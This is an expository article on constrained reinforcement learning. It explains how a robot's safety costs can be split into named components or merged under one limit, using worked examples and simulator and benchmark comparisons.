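# Splitting safety costs by constraint in reinforcement learning

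## Constrained reinforcement learning and its cost signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Many tasks also have safety rules. Constrained reinforcement learning expresses such a rule as a cost, a number that goes up whenever the program breaks the rule, and caps the total. A designer with several rules can add all the costs together under a single cap, or split them by constraint, keeping a separate named cost and cap for each rule.

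In an invented example, a small wheeled robot earns reward for driving fast around a circle. Its designer allows it to exceed a speed limit on an average of at most 20 steps per episode, and to leave a marked boundary on an average of at most 5. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments whose code includes a similar task, used for debugging, that rewards running in a circle.

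### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns. At each time step $t$ it gets the state $s_t$, a description of the world at that moment (here the robot's position, heading and speed), and picks an action $a_t$, such as a motor setting. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$. Most current systems use a neural network for the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$. After each action the environment returns a reward $r_t$, a single number. An episode is one run of the task from start to end.

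The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Chance can enter through the policy and through the environment, so training aims at the expected value of that sum,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that $\pi$ produces. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1 this is a plain total. With $\gamma$ slightly below 1, later rewards count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. A tutorial page, OpenAI's *Part 1*, notes that practitioners often mix the two: they optimise the plain total but use a discount when they estimate future rewards. For costs the mix is more awkward than for rewards. "At most 5 steps out of bounds" has an obvious meaning as a plain total. Under $\gamma = 0.99$, a step out of bounds at time 100 counts as about 0.37 of a step, and the designer's 5 no longer refers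 to anything she could count on a video of the robot.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The agent cannot look these numbers up, so it learns an estimate of $V$ from experience, usually with another neural network. That estimate is the critic. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to move $\theta$. For a plain total it is

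$$\nabla_\theta J_r = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The update makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, with a larger change when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

The same arithmetic applies to a cost. Suppose the robot is close to the boundary and can take a turn wide to keep its speed. A reward critic might estimate the wide turn's advantage at +3, while a critic for the boundary cost estimates it at +0.5, meaning half an extra step out of bounds on average. Because a positive cost advantage counts against the turn while a positive reward advantage favors it, something has to determine how much cost counts relative to reward.

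### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds $k$ cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and $k$ limits $d_1, \dots, d_k$. Each cost has its own cost return,

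$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

For the robot, $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The speeding cost $c_1$ is 1 on every step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise, with $d_1 = 20$. The boundary cost $c_2$ is 1 on every step outside the line, with $d_2 = 5$.

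The feasible set consists of the policies that meet every limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this set is not empty. This assumption becomes stronger as $k$ grows, because each limit may be met by some policy even if no policy meets them all.

Constrained Markov decision processes have allowed for several costs from the start. Researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which treats a controller that optimises one objective under bounds on several others. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) had already dealt with one reward under several inequality constraints. A single cost would have been of little use in Altman's field of application, communication networks. His *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes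 networks that carry voice, video and data together, where different applications need different bounds on delay, loss and throughput. Safe reinforcement learning with a single cost is therefore the special case $k = 1$.

### Cost, constraint and violation

*Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2023) studies an agent that receives a reward and a vector of $M$ cost signals at each time step. A constraint applies to the whole policy rather than to any single step, and requires the expected total of one of those costs to stay at or below its limit.

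Requirements can take forms other than a limit on the expected total. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with a fuel limit that must hold at every moment, a limit on expected CO2, and a limit on the risk of wear and tear. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases where an average is unsuitable, such as a robot arm that can be irreversibly damaged if its torque exceeds the maximum even once. The circling robot could stay in bounds for 95 episodes and then spend 100 steps outside in each of the next 5. It would still satisfy the boundary constraint, because its average would be exactly 5 steps per episode.

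Papers use "violation" inconsistently, to mean either a single unsafe event or a cost return above its limit. Kushwaha and colleagues use both senses in one survey. They write that constraint $i$ "is violated" when $J_i$ exceeds $d_i$, and that a rule that must hold at each step allows "no violations at all". If the robot speeds on 12 steps of every episode, counting events gives 12 violations per episode, but comparing the average with the limit of 20 gives none. It is safer to say that an agent breaks a rule at a step, and that a policy exceeds a limit.

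### Why safety stays apart from reward

An obvious alternative to constraints is to subtract penalties from the reward and train an ordinary agent on $r - w_1 c_1 - w_2 c_2$ with fixed weights. Ray and colleagues object that there is no invertible map between a safety requirement and the correct weight, or at least none that a designer could check before running the algorithm. The robot's designer knows that she wants at most 5 steps out of bounds, but she can't work out from this whether $w_2$ should be 0.3 or 30. The answer depends on how much reward the robot can gain by going out of bounds, which nobody knows until it has trained. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small, and may learn nothing, perhaps just standing still, if it is too large. Having two rules makes the right weights harder to find, since a heavier penalty on speeding can also change how often the robot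 goes out of bounds.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same argument for deep learning in general. It argues that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off but does not set the level of the constraint, so finding an acceptable coefficient often takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial.

Sometimes no weight works. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. From the left, the agent can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that begins on the right receives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The average cost must not exceed 0. If three quarters of the episodes begin on the left, the best policy moves right in one third of them. Those moves add 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 to the average cost,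 and the episodes that begin on the right subtract 0.25.

With a penalty weight $w$ on the cost, moving right is worth $1 - w$. The agent always moves right if $w$ is below 1, which exceeds the limit, and never does if $w$ is above 1, which earns half of the reward that the limit would allow. At exactly 1 both actions are worth the same, so the agent has no incentive to move right one time in three.

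It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A finite Markov decision process without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the post cites a result from Altman's book that $k$ constraints require randomising in at most $k$ states. In a task with thousands of states, that is very little randomisation, so the usual difficulty with fixed weights is probably finding them.

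Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed weight does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. They argue that constraints solve both this problem and the problem of choosing weights. Their case on safety during learning is weaker, because they acknowledge that the formalism does not by itself supply a way to stay within the limits during training. In their benchmark, they compared algorithms with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that ignored costs, and averaged the results over 18 environments. Constrained Policy Optimization, which computes a new penalty at every update to enforce the constraint throughout training, still finished with 59% of PPO's excess cost. A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty weight, or multiplier, finished with about 3% of unmodified PPO's excess cost but only 24% of its return. Whether an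 algorithm meets a limit, and how much reward it loses in doing so, therefore has to be tested.

Ray and colleagues also observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. The limit marks that point. With a fixed penalty, which has no such limit, training continues to give up reward to reduce the robot's speeding from 20 steps to 10 and then to 0, even though the designer was content with 20.

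### Costs can be wrong too

People still have to write the cost functions, and they make mistakes. Ray and colleagues address this objection themselves. AI safety researchers have long worried about reward functions that look correct but lead to bad behaviour. Cost functions can fail in the same way, so constrained reinforcement learning might only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Such mistakes are easy to make. If the circling robot's boundary cost depends only on the position of its centre, nearly half the chassis can hang over the line without incurring a cost.

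They reply that constraints are compatible with the methods other researchers use to address misspecified rewards. A technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating the "don'ts" from the "dos" makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be of little help with the next.

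This is plausible but remains a conjecture. The Safety Gym benchmark does not test it, because the benchmark uses hand-written costs on fixed kinds of object. The conjecture also does not resolve the complaint. Moving a wrong cost out of the reward does not correct it, although its total is then at least a separate number, in units that a person can check against what the robot did.

If a cost can be reused across tasks because it refers to one forbidden thing, then speeding and leaving the boundary ought to be separate costs. In their experiments, however, Ray and colleagues combined all safety requirements into a single constraint, with a cost of 1 for any kind of unsafe interaction, even though their software also reports a cost for each kind of hazard. The robot's designer, who has recorded 20 steps of speeding and 5 steps out of bounds, must likewise choose whether to treat these as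 two constraints or as one constraint with 25 unsafe steps.

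## How a safety cost is divided into named components

The designer must write a formula for each rule's cost, called the component cost, before deciding how many constraints to set. A combined cost merges all the component costs into one number. Most component formulas are short, but two reasonable formulas for the same rule can rank two runs in opposite orders.

### Formulas for the common rules

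Speed has the simplest formula. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, a documentation page for the successor to Safety Gym, uses the same speeding cost as the circling-robot example:

$$c_{\text{speed}} = \mathbf{1}[v_t > v_{\max}], \qquad v_t = \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The developers set $v_{\max}$ to half the top speed that PPO, which ignores costs, reached after a million training steps. For the four-legged Ant robot, $v_{\max}$ is 2.6222. For the Swimmer, they count only forward speed because it moves by oscillating from side to side. The thresholds have changed between versions. A humanoid running at a speed of 2 stays below the version 0 threshold of 2.3475 but exceeds the version 1 threshold of 1.4149 on every step.

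Unlike the documentation, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the software, defines this cost as the robot's speed, the Euclidean norm of its velocity. The paper's results fit the documentation better. PPO's Ant finished with a cost of about 944 per episode, which is a plausible count of speeding steps in an episode of 1,000 steps. If the cost were the sum of the speeds at each step, the Ant's average speed would be below 1 metre per second, but PPO can drive it at about 5.

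A more recent list comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors. They use five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries. Their main formulas, in a common notation, are:

| Rule | Cost at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Speed, binary (the default) | $m\,\mathbf{1}[v_t > v_{\max}]$ |
| Speed, graded | $m\max(0,\; v_t - v_{\max})$ |
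| Boundary | $m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{robot outside}]$ |
| Square hazard zone | $m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{robot inside}]$ |
| Round hazard zone | $m\max(0,\; 1 - x_t/r)$ |
| Round hazard zone, for a foot | $m\,[\max(0,\; 1 - x_t/r)]^2$ |
| Forbidden contact | $m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{contact}]$ |
| Height | $m\max(0,\; h_t - h_{\max})/\delta$ |

Here $m$ is a fixed scale that differs between tasks, $x_t$ is the distance to the centre of the zone and $r$ is the zone's radius. The cost of a round zone therefore grows from 0 at the edge to $m$ at the centre. The height rule limits the height of a humanoid's centre of mass, as if the robot were walking under a low ceiling. The limit falls from 1.30 metres at the easiest level to 1.00 at the hardest. The constant $\delta$ sets how quickly the cost rises, and a robot that is $\delta$ over the limit incurs a cost of $m$ per step. Forbidden contact covers collisions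 with solid obstacles and a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet held off the floor.

### Binary and graded costs

A binary cost counts the steps on which the robot violates a constraint, while a graded cost also measures how severe each violation is. Suppose a hazard zone has a radius of 0.5 metres and $m = 1$. On one run, the robot follows the inside edge of the zone for six steps. On another, it cuts through the middle and is inside for only three.

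| Path | Distance from centre at each step (m) | Binary | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 0.45, six times | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Through the middle | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.08 |

The edge path is twice as bad as the other under the binary cost and less than half as bad under the linear cost. Under the squared cost, its cost is very small. If the zone is a patch of wet paint, the binary cost is probably right, since any entry spoils the floor. If the zone represents heat around a furnace, a graded cost matches the harm more closely.

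A binary cost also doesn't increase if a robot that is already over the speed limit on a given step goes even faster, whereas a graded cost always gives the speeding robot a reason to slow down. But the limit on a binary cost with $m = 1$ is easier to interpret. A designer can readily understand "at most 20 steps of speeding", while "at most 20 units of excess speed, summed over steps" takes some working out.

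Tomilin and colleagues use a limit of 25 in all eight tasks, but it has no common meaning across them because some costs count events and others add up scaled distances. At the easiest level, PPO, which ignores the costs, stayed below 25 in only two tasks, one with a low ceiling and one with a path strewn with hazard zones. The limit was therefore too loose in those tasks to rule out PPO's behavior. Both tasks use graded costs, but grading can't be the whole explanation, because PPO exceeded the limit in another task with graded zones.

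### Ten steps with two rules

The circling robot from the earlier example has two binary costs. Suppose it speeds on steps 3 to 6 of a ten-step run and is out of bounds on steps 5 to 8.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Boundary cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
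| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Any-violation indicator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The any-violation indicator is 1 on each step when the robot breaks at least one rule, and 0 on the others. It differs from the sum only on steps 5 and 6, when the robot breaks both rules. For any set of binary costs that are 0 or 1, the expected totals obey

$$\max_i J_i \;\le\; J_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \sum_i J_i.$$

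The indicator's total equals the sum of the component totals if the robot never breaks two rules at once. It equals the largest component total if the robot breaks one particular rule whenever it breaks any other.

Knowing both combined totals isn't enough to recover the components. A robot that speeds on six steps and is out of bounds on two of those steps also gets a sum of 8 and an indicator total of 6. The two robots need different corrections, and one may be within both of the designer's limits while the other is not. If the simulator reports the component costs, they can be used to distinguish the two robots.

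### What simulators report

Safety Gym reports both separate costs and a combined cost. At every step, the environment returns a dictionary, `info`, with an entry `cost_{kind}` for each kind of cost present. The unsafe elements are hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The user chooses which kinds appear and which of them carry a constraint. The entry `cost` holds the combined cost, which is either the sum or an indicator of any violation. If the robot stands in a hazard zone while touching a vase, and both kinds have a binary cost, each component entry is 1, and `cost` is 2 if it is the sum or 1 if it is the indicator. The software doesn't set the cost limits. Ray and colleagues regard that as the designer's job.

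Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, moves the cost out of the `info` dictionary. Its step function returns a single cost alongside the reward and `info`. The `constrain_indicator` option, which is on by default, makes all costs either 1 or 0 at each step. If "all" includes the combined cost, the ten-step run would have a total cost of 6 in a default environment.

Driving simulators differ more. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* gives a cost function that checks in order whether the car is off the road, has hit a vehicle, or has hit an object. The function stops at the first condition that holds and returns that event's cost, which is 1 by default. A car that leaves the road and hits a cone on the same step therefore gets a cost of 1 for leaving the road and nothing for the cone. If the circling robot's costs were computed this way, with the boundary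 checked first, the total would be 6, with 4 steps counted for the boundary and 2 for speeding, which is half the number of steps on which the robot speeds.

The step information in MetaDrive has separate true-or-false flags for crashes and for leaving the road, which a designer can use to build component costs. It also includes the car's speed. Speeding has no cost by default, and in the standard environment the reward increases with speed.

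SMARTS, another driving simulator, names the most components. Its `Costs` record has eleven fields, including `collisions`, `off_road`, `speed_limit` and `wrong_way`. Others cover comfort, jerk, steps taken and distance to the destination, none of which is a safety rule in the usual sense. The record belongs to a package of performance metrics, and a separate module turns costs into scores. Anyone who wants to use these fields as constraints has to pick out the safety ones first, because a limit on distance to the destination, for example, would put part of the task back among the safety rules.

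PowerZoo, a set of power-system environments, has the clearest separation. Its *Reward and Cost Split* explains that the software collects every reported quantity whose name begins with `cost_` and lists them in `info['constraint_costs']`. Each task can then select which components count as constraints. One task for a small data-centre grid selects broken service agreements, overheating and power shortfall. For algorithms that accept only one cost, a wrapper reduces the selected components to a single number. Adding a component takes one line of code, but a developer who reported a fuel bill as `cost_fuel` would add an expense to the safety costs by mistake.

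### Where to draw the lines

Safety Gym divides costs by kind of object. This works well in a simulator, which tracks what the robot touches, and each kind poses a different problem. A robot can drive through a hazard zone but not through a pillar, and it has to predict where a gremlin will go. The division is less natural for a designer who cares about collisions in general. She has to split a limit of 5 collisions per episode into separate limits for vases, pillars and gremlins, and she may have no reason to prefer any particular split.

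Physical quantity is a firmer basis for dividing a safety cost. PowerZoo measures line overloads in megawatts, overheating in degrees, and voltage errors in per unit (fractions of the normal voltage). Adding a 5-megawatt overload to a voltage error of 0.05 gives 5.05, and the voltage error makes up about 1% of that total, however dangerous it is. These quantities need separate components, or at least a deliberate conversion between them.

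Severity is harder to handle. A graded cost makes a bad violation count for more, but it also fixes how many mild violations equal a severe one. With the linear hazard cost, ten steps at 0.45 metres from the centre cost as much as one step at the centre. With the squared cost, it takes a hundred. A designer who would accept neither ratio needs separate components for shallow and deep entries. The hazard path in CRAX instead adds a cost for falling over to the cost for stepping in hazard zones, so one total covers both a slight entry into a zone and a fall.

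The exchange rate suggests a general test. Two kinds of violation can share a component if the designer would accept one more of one kind in return for one fewer of the other. If she wouldn't, or can't say, they should be separate. Speeding and leaving the boundary fail the test because she allows four times as much of one as of the other. The test doesn't determine how finely to divide the cost, though, and each extra component adds a limit that someone has to choose.

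### When one event triggers two costs

Some elements in Safety Gym have several kinds of cost. Ray and colleagues penalise the robot for touching a vase and for moving it, and a robot that knocks a vase across the floor does both. If touching and moving have separate cost components, a single knock adds 2 to the sum and sets the any-violation indicator to 1.

Adding the components can count the same violation twice, depending on the rules. On steps 5 and 6 of the ten-step run, the robot was both speeding and out of bounds. Each would have been wrong on its own, so counting 2 per step is fair. But touching a vase and moving it are nearly the same event, so a sum that includes both gives vases double weight, even if no one chose that weighting. Keeping the components separate doesn't remove the duplication, but it makes it easy to spot because the two totals rise and fall together.

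The same problem can arise inside one component. In the six-legged robot task, Tomilin and colleagues add up the contacts over all restricted feet, so two feet on the floor incur twice the cost of one. On the hazard path, they count only the deepest foot in each zone, so a second foot there adds no cost. Both choices are defensible, but "contact" means something different in each.

A cost can also duplicate a penalty in the reward. In MetaDrive, driving off the road gives a cost of 1 and, by default, sets the reward for that step to −5. Training under a cost limit therefore discourages leaving the road through both the cost and the reward, and only the cost's effect depends on the limit. PowerZoo advises users to keep safety violations out of the reward.

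### Rare events and unnamed hazards

A component with few violations gives the agent little to learn from. Suppose the circling robot also has to avoid a vase, and touches it once in 50 episodes on average. If each training update uses 20 episodes, about two thirds of the updates contain no contact ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). The measured cost per episode is 0 in those updates and at least 0.05 in the rest, while the true average is 0.02. If the limit is 0.03, the robot appears to be either perfectly safe or well over the limit, when its true cost is slightly below it.

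Adding the vase cost to the speeding cost hides the one contact in a total made up mostly of speeding, and contact data remains just as scarce. Dividing the costs more finely makes the shortage worse. If a designer splits "contact" into five kinds of object, contacts of each kind may be too rare to learn from. This is probably the best reason to keep similar events in one component.

A graded warning cost can help, because a robot comes near objects far more often than it hits them. Fields such as `dist_to_obstacles` and `vehicle_gap` in SMARTS suggest what to measure. But a limit on closeness is a different rule from the designer's original aim of keeping the vase unbroken. It also restricts a robot that passes near the vase with perfect control, and the designer has to decide how close is too close.

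Some hazards have no component. In the easier of the two constrained versions of Safety Gym's navigation task, Ray and colleagues deliberately don't penalise the robot for hitting the one vase in the scene. The same omission can happen by accident. MetaDrive's documentation lists a cost of 1 for hitting a human, but the cost function printed there has no line for that event, so a car that hits only a pedestrian while on the road gets a cost of 0. The code that ends episodes records the collision, but the cost function doesn't use that record.

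An any-violation indicator checks only the listed rules, so it misses any hazard they leave out. MASA's *Cost Function*, which documents a safe reinforcement learning library, defines the cost as a function only of the labels attached to a state. If nobody has labelled the wet floor, driving over it adds no cost. Designers can reduce the risk by recording more quantities than they constrain, as PowerZoo's full list allows. An unconstrained record won't change what the agent learns, but it gives a person some chance of noticing the hazard.

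### Dividing a cost among agents

When several robots work together, a designer can also divide a cost according to which robot caused it. Ji and colleagues give each agent its own costs and limits, so two rules for three robots make six constraints. This works for speeding, since each robot has its own speed, but it works less well when three robots push one heavy package into a wall.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, address that case. They start from a single team cost, based on the deepest violation so far in the episode. Suppose the package overlaps an obstacle by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 metres on four successive steps. The costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, because only a new maximum adds anything, and they total 0.4, the depth of the worst overlap. The method then calculates how strongly each robot's action at each step affects the violation over the whole episode. If $z_{i,t}$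 is that sensitivity for robot $i$ and $\Delta c_t$ is the team cost at step $t$, robot $i$ receives

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $N$ is the number of robots. With sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the three robots divide the second step's cost of 0.2 into 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The average is still 0.2.

This method divides a cost among robots rather than rules. The robots' shares always average to the team cost, and the team keeps one limit and one multiplier. The shares don't show which rule the team broke. The method merges rules before it divides the cost, so when the shared requirement has several parts, the team cost depends only on whichever part is worst at that moment. If the package is 0.1 metres into one obstacle and 0.3 metres into another, the cost is based on 0.3, and the smaller overlap doesn't affect it. Rules that apply to individual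 robots are not part of this division and have their own costs and multipliers.

Dividing the cost into shares seems to help in simulation. With one obstacle, teams trained with SafeDiSTL delivered the package without a collision in 35.6% of test episodes, compared with 7.0% for teams trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives every robot the same shared cost. With three obstacles the figures were 3.5% and 2.2%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. The other methods also used an ordinary per-step cost instead of the running maximum, so the improvement can't be attributed to the division alone.

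A robot can receive a large share of the cost without being at fault. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivity measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot pushing the package away from the wall can receive as large a share as one pushing it into the wall.

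## One combined limit or a separate limit for each component

The circling robot's designer could replace her limits of 20 steps of speeding and 5 steps out of bounds with a single limit of 25 on the sum, but this would be much weaker than the two separate limits.

### What a summed limit permits

Suppose a policy meets both limits, so that $J_1 \le d_1$ and $J_2 \le d_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives

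$$J_1 + J_2 \le d_1 + d_2,$$

so the policy also meets the summed limit. The converse fails. A robot that never speeds but spends 24 steps per episode out of bounds has cost returns of $(0, 24)$. Its total is below 25, yet it exceeds the boundary limit almost fivefold.

On a graph of $J_2$ against $J_1$, the policies that meet both limits lie in a rectangle 20 wide and 5 high. Those that meet the summed limit lie in a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(25,0)$ and $(0,25)$. The rectangle covers 32% of the triangle. For $k$ rules with equal limits, the corresponding share is $k!/k^k$, which is 22% for three rules and 4% for five. These shares only compare the sizes of regions and don't give the chance that a trained robot ends up outside the rectangle.

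The damage from merging the limits depends on which violation earns the most reward per unit of cost, which the designer may not know before training. Suppose each step of speeding earns 1 extra point and each step out of bounds earns 3. Under the two separate limits, the best robot speeds on 20 steps and leaves the boundary on 5, for 35 extra points. Under the summed limit, it can earn 75 by spending all 25 steps out of bounds. If the rewards were swapped, the best robot under the summed limit would speed on 25 steps and never leave the boundary, exceeding the separate speeding limit by only 5 steps.

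### What an any-violation limit permits

The any-violation indicator behaves differently from the sum. At each step it equals the largest of the binary component costs. The largest of several non-negative numbers is at least as big as each one and no bigger than their sum, so

$$c_i \;\le\; \max_j c_j \;\le\; \sum_j c_j.$$

Adding over steps and averaging over episodes gives the earlier bounds, $J_i \le J_{\text{any}} \le \sum_j J_j$, for every component $i$. If the designer caps $J_{\text{any}}$ at the smallest of her limits, every component stays within its own limit, because $J_i \le J_{\text{any}} \le \min_j d_j \le d_i$.

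For the robot, that means at most 5 unsafe steps of any kind. The boundary limit still holds, but a robot that stays inside the boundary may now speed on only 5 steps instead of 20. With the first set of payoffs, the best robot earns 20 extra points, compared with 35 under the separate limits. It speeds and leaves the boundary on the same 5 steps because a second violation on a step does not increase the indicator.

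A looser cap makes this worse. With a cap of 25 on the indicator, the robot can break both rules on the same 25 steps, with cost returns of $(25, 25)$. Any cap between 5 and 25 accepts some robots that break the designer's limits and rejects some that meet them. For instance, a cap of 12 accepts a robot that breaks the limits by being out of bounds for 12 steps, but rejects one that meets them by speeding on 20 steps and leaving the boundary on 5 others.

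### The case for separate limits

An unweighted sum treats every unit of cost as equally important, even though harms differ in severity. Ray and colleagues write that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk, as an argument for counting all costs during training, including those below the limit. This is reasonable if each unit stands for roughly the same harm, but it is a poor assumption for a robot that can either brush against a vase or run into a person.

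Fixed weights could express the difference. If one step out of bounds is as bad as four steps of speeding, the designer can require $J_1 + 4J_2 \le 40$, where 40 is the weighted total at her two limits. The robot with cost returns of $(0, 24)$ now scores 96 and fails, but $(0, 10)$ and $(40, 0)$ both pass, each at twice a limit. In general, if she divides each of $k$ costs by its limit and caps the total at $k$, a policy can exceed one limit by a factor of up to $k$. Lowering the cap to 20 would enforce both limits, but it would also reject $(20, 5)$, which meets both. The boundary of the weighted cap is a straight line on the graph, so it cannot match the rectangle that the separate limits allow. Some weights do reproduce the best reward available under the separate limits, but the designer gets them by first solving the problem with separate limits.

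Components may also be measured in different units, as overloads and voltage errors are in a power system. Separate limits don't require the designer to convert these costs to a common unit. She could remove the units by dividing each cost by its limit, but she would still have to choose a limit for each component.

This also answers much of the complaint that each added limit is one more number to choose. A weighted sum of $k$ costs needs $k$ weights and a cap, but scaling them all by the same positive factor leaves the constraint unchanged, so there are $k$ free choices, as many as with $k$ separate limits. The plain sum needs only one choice because it implicitly fixes the ratios between the weights. The complaint is stronger when the designer has no view about the individual rules, for example because she only cares about collisions in general.

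Even with suitable weights, a merged cost lets a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another. A robot that learns to stop speeding can spend more time out of bounds and still meet the combined limit. Whether that is bad depends on what the designer wants. If the violations damage different kinds of stock but the same budget pays for all repairs, total harm is what matters and the trade is fine. Separate limits would then give the wrong answer. Under them, 21 steps of speeding with no boundary violations would fail, while 20 steps of speeding with 5 steps out of bounds would pass, even though the second is worse on both the sum and the weighted sum.

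The argument for separate limits therefore applies only where the designer would refuse to accept more of one cost in exchange for less of the other. If the speed limit protects the robot's motor and the boundary protects people on the other side, less wear on the motor does not compensate those people for more boundary crossings. The designer can also use both approaches together, for example by setting separate limits of 20 and 5 and a limit of 22 on the total, because a constrained Markov decision process treats the total as just another cost.

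### Why benchmarks merged the costs

Merging safety costs into one limit makes it easier for benchmarks to rank algorithms. Ray and colleagues combined every Safety Gym requirement into one constraint for their experiments, and they rank any agent that fails its constraint below every agent that satisfies it. With a single cost, checking whether an agent satisfies the constraint takes one comparison.

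Other researchers adopted the single constraint along with the benchmark. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) train agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of their surroundings. They define the problem with a set of costs and limits, then restrict themselves to one constraint "without loss of generality". That is fair for the algorithm, which could presumably repeat the same steps for a second cost, but it isn't true of the problem, since $(0, 24)$ is acceptable in one version and not in the other.

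Merging the costs loses little in Huang and colleagues' case, though, because they aim for costs near zero, and if a sum of non-negative costs is zero, every component is zero too. On five tasks in which the agent sees through a camera, one version of SafeDreamer earned rewards similar to those of an earlier method, LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost. When the total is that low, there is little room for one component to rise while another falls. Merging matters more at the limit of 25 used in many Safety-Gymnasium experiments.

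A benchmark can also set several limits for training and still report one score per agent. The score could show whether the agent meets all its limits, or give its largest ratio of cost return to limit. Different scores can rank the same agents differently.

### An experiment with component limits

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained agents with a limit on each cost component, then scored them on the benchmark's usual total. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a small car drives to goals (CarGoal2), presses buttons (CarButton2) or pushes a box (CarPush2). Each component had its own budget, cost critic and multiplier, but the total had no limit of its own. They trained for three million steps per task with five random seeds, and tested each combination of budgets on 1,000 episodes per seed.

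The budgets aren't quite the limits $d_i$ of the earlier examples. If $X_i$ is the total of component $i$ in one episode and $b_i$ is its budget, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; X_i - b_i)\big] \le 0,$$

apart from a small tolerance. It restricts the average excess over the budget, so a clean episode can't make up for a bad one. The policy takes the budgets as inputs, and training samples each one independently between 0 and 30. A single trained policy can therefore run under many combinations.

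| Task and components | Budgets | Return | Component costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2: hazards, vase contact, vase movement | 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 2.66, 0.34, 1.67 | 4.30 |
| | 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 5.89, 0.29, 1.52 | 7.40 |
| | 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 1.38, 0.38, 1.99 | 3.38 |
| | 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 2.36, 0.87, 5.16 | 7.53 |
| | 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 6.55, 0.82, 5.92 | 12.45 |
| | 25, 25, 25 | 16.36 | 13.72, 2.19, 14.25 | 27.85 |
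| CarButton2: wrong buttons, gremlins, hazards | 0, 0, 0 | −0.23 | 1.80, 1.73, 1.63 | 5.07 |
| | 0, 25, 0 | 2.76 | 1.43, 7.08, 2.06 | 10.51 |
| | 15, 15, 15 | 5.64 | 6.27, 5.81, 5.34 | 16.86 |
| | 25, 25, 25 | 7.34 | 13.56, 12.06, 11.33 | 35.93 |
| CarPush2: hazards, pillars | 0, 0 | 0.95 | 1.59, 1.22 | 2.81 |
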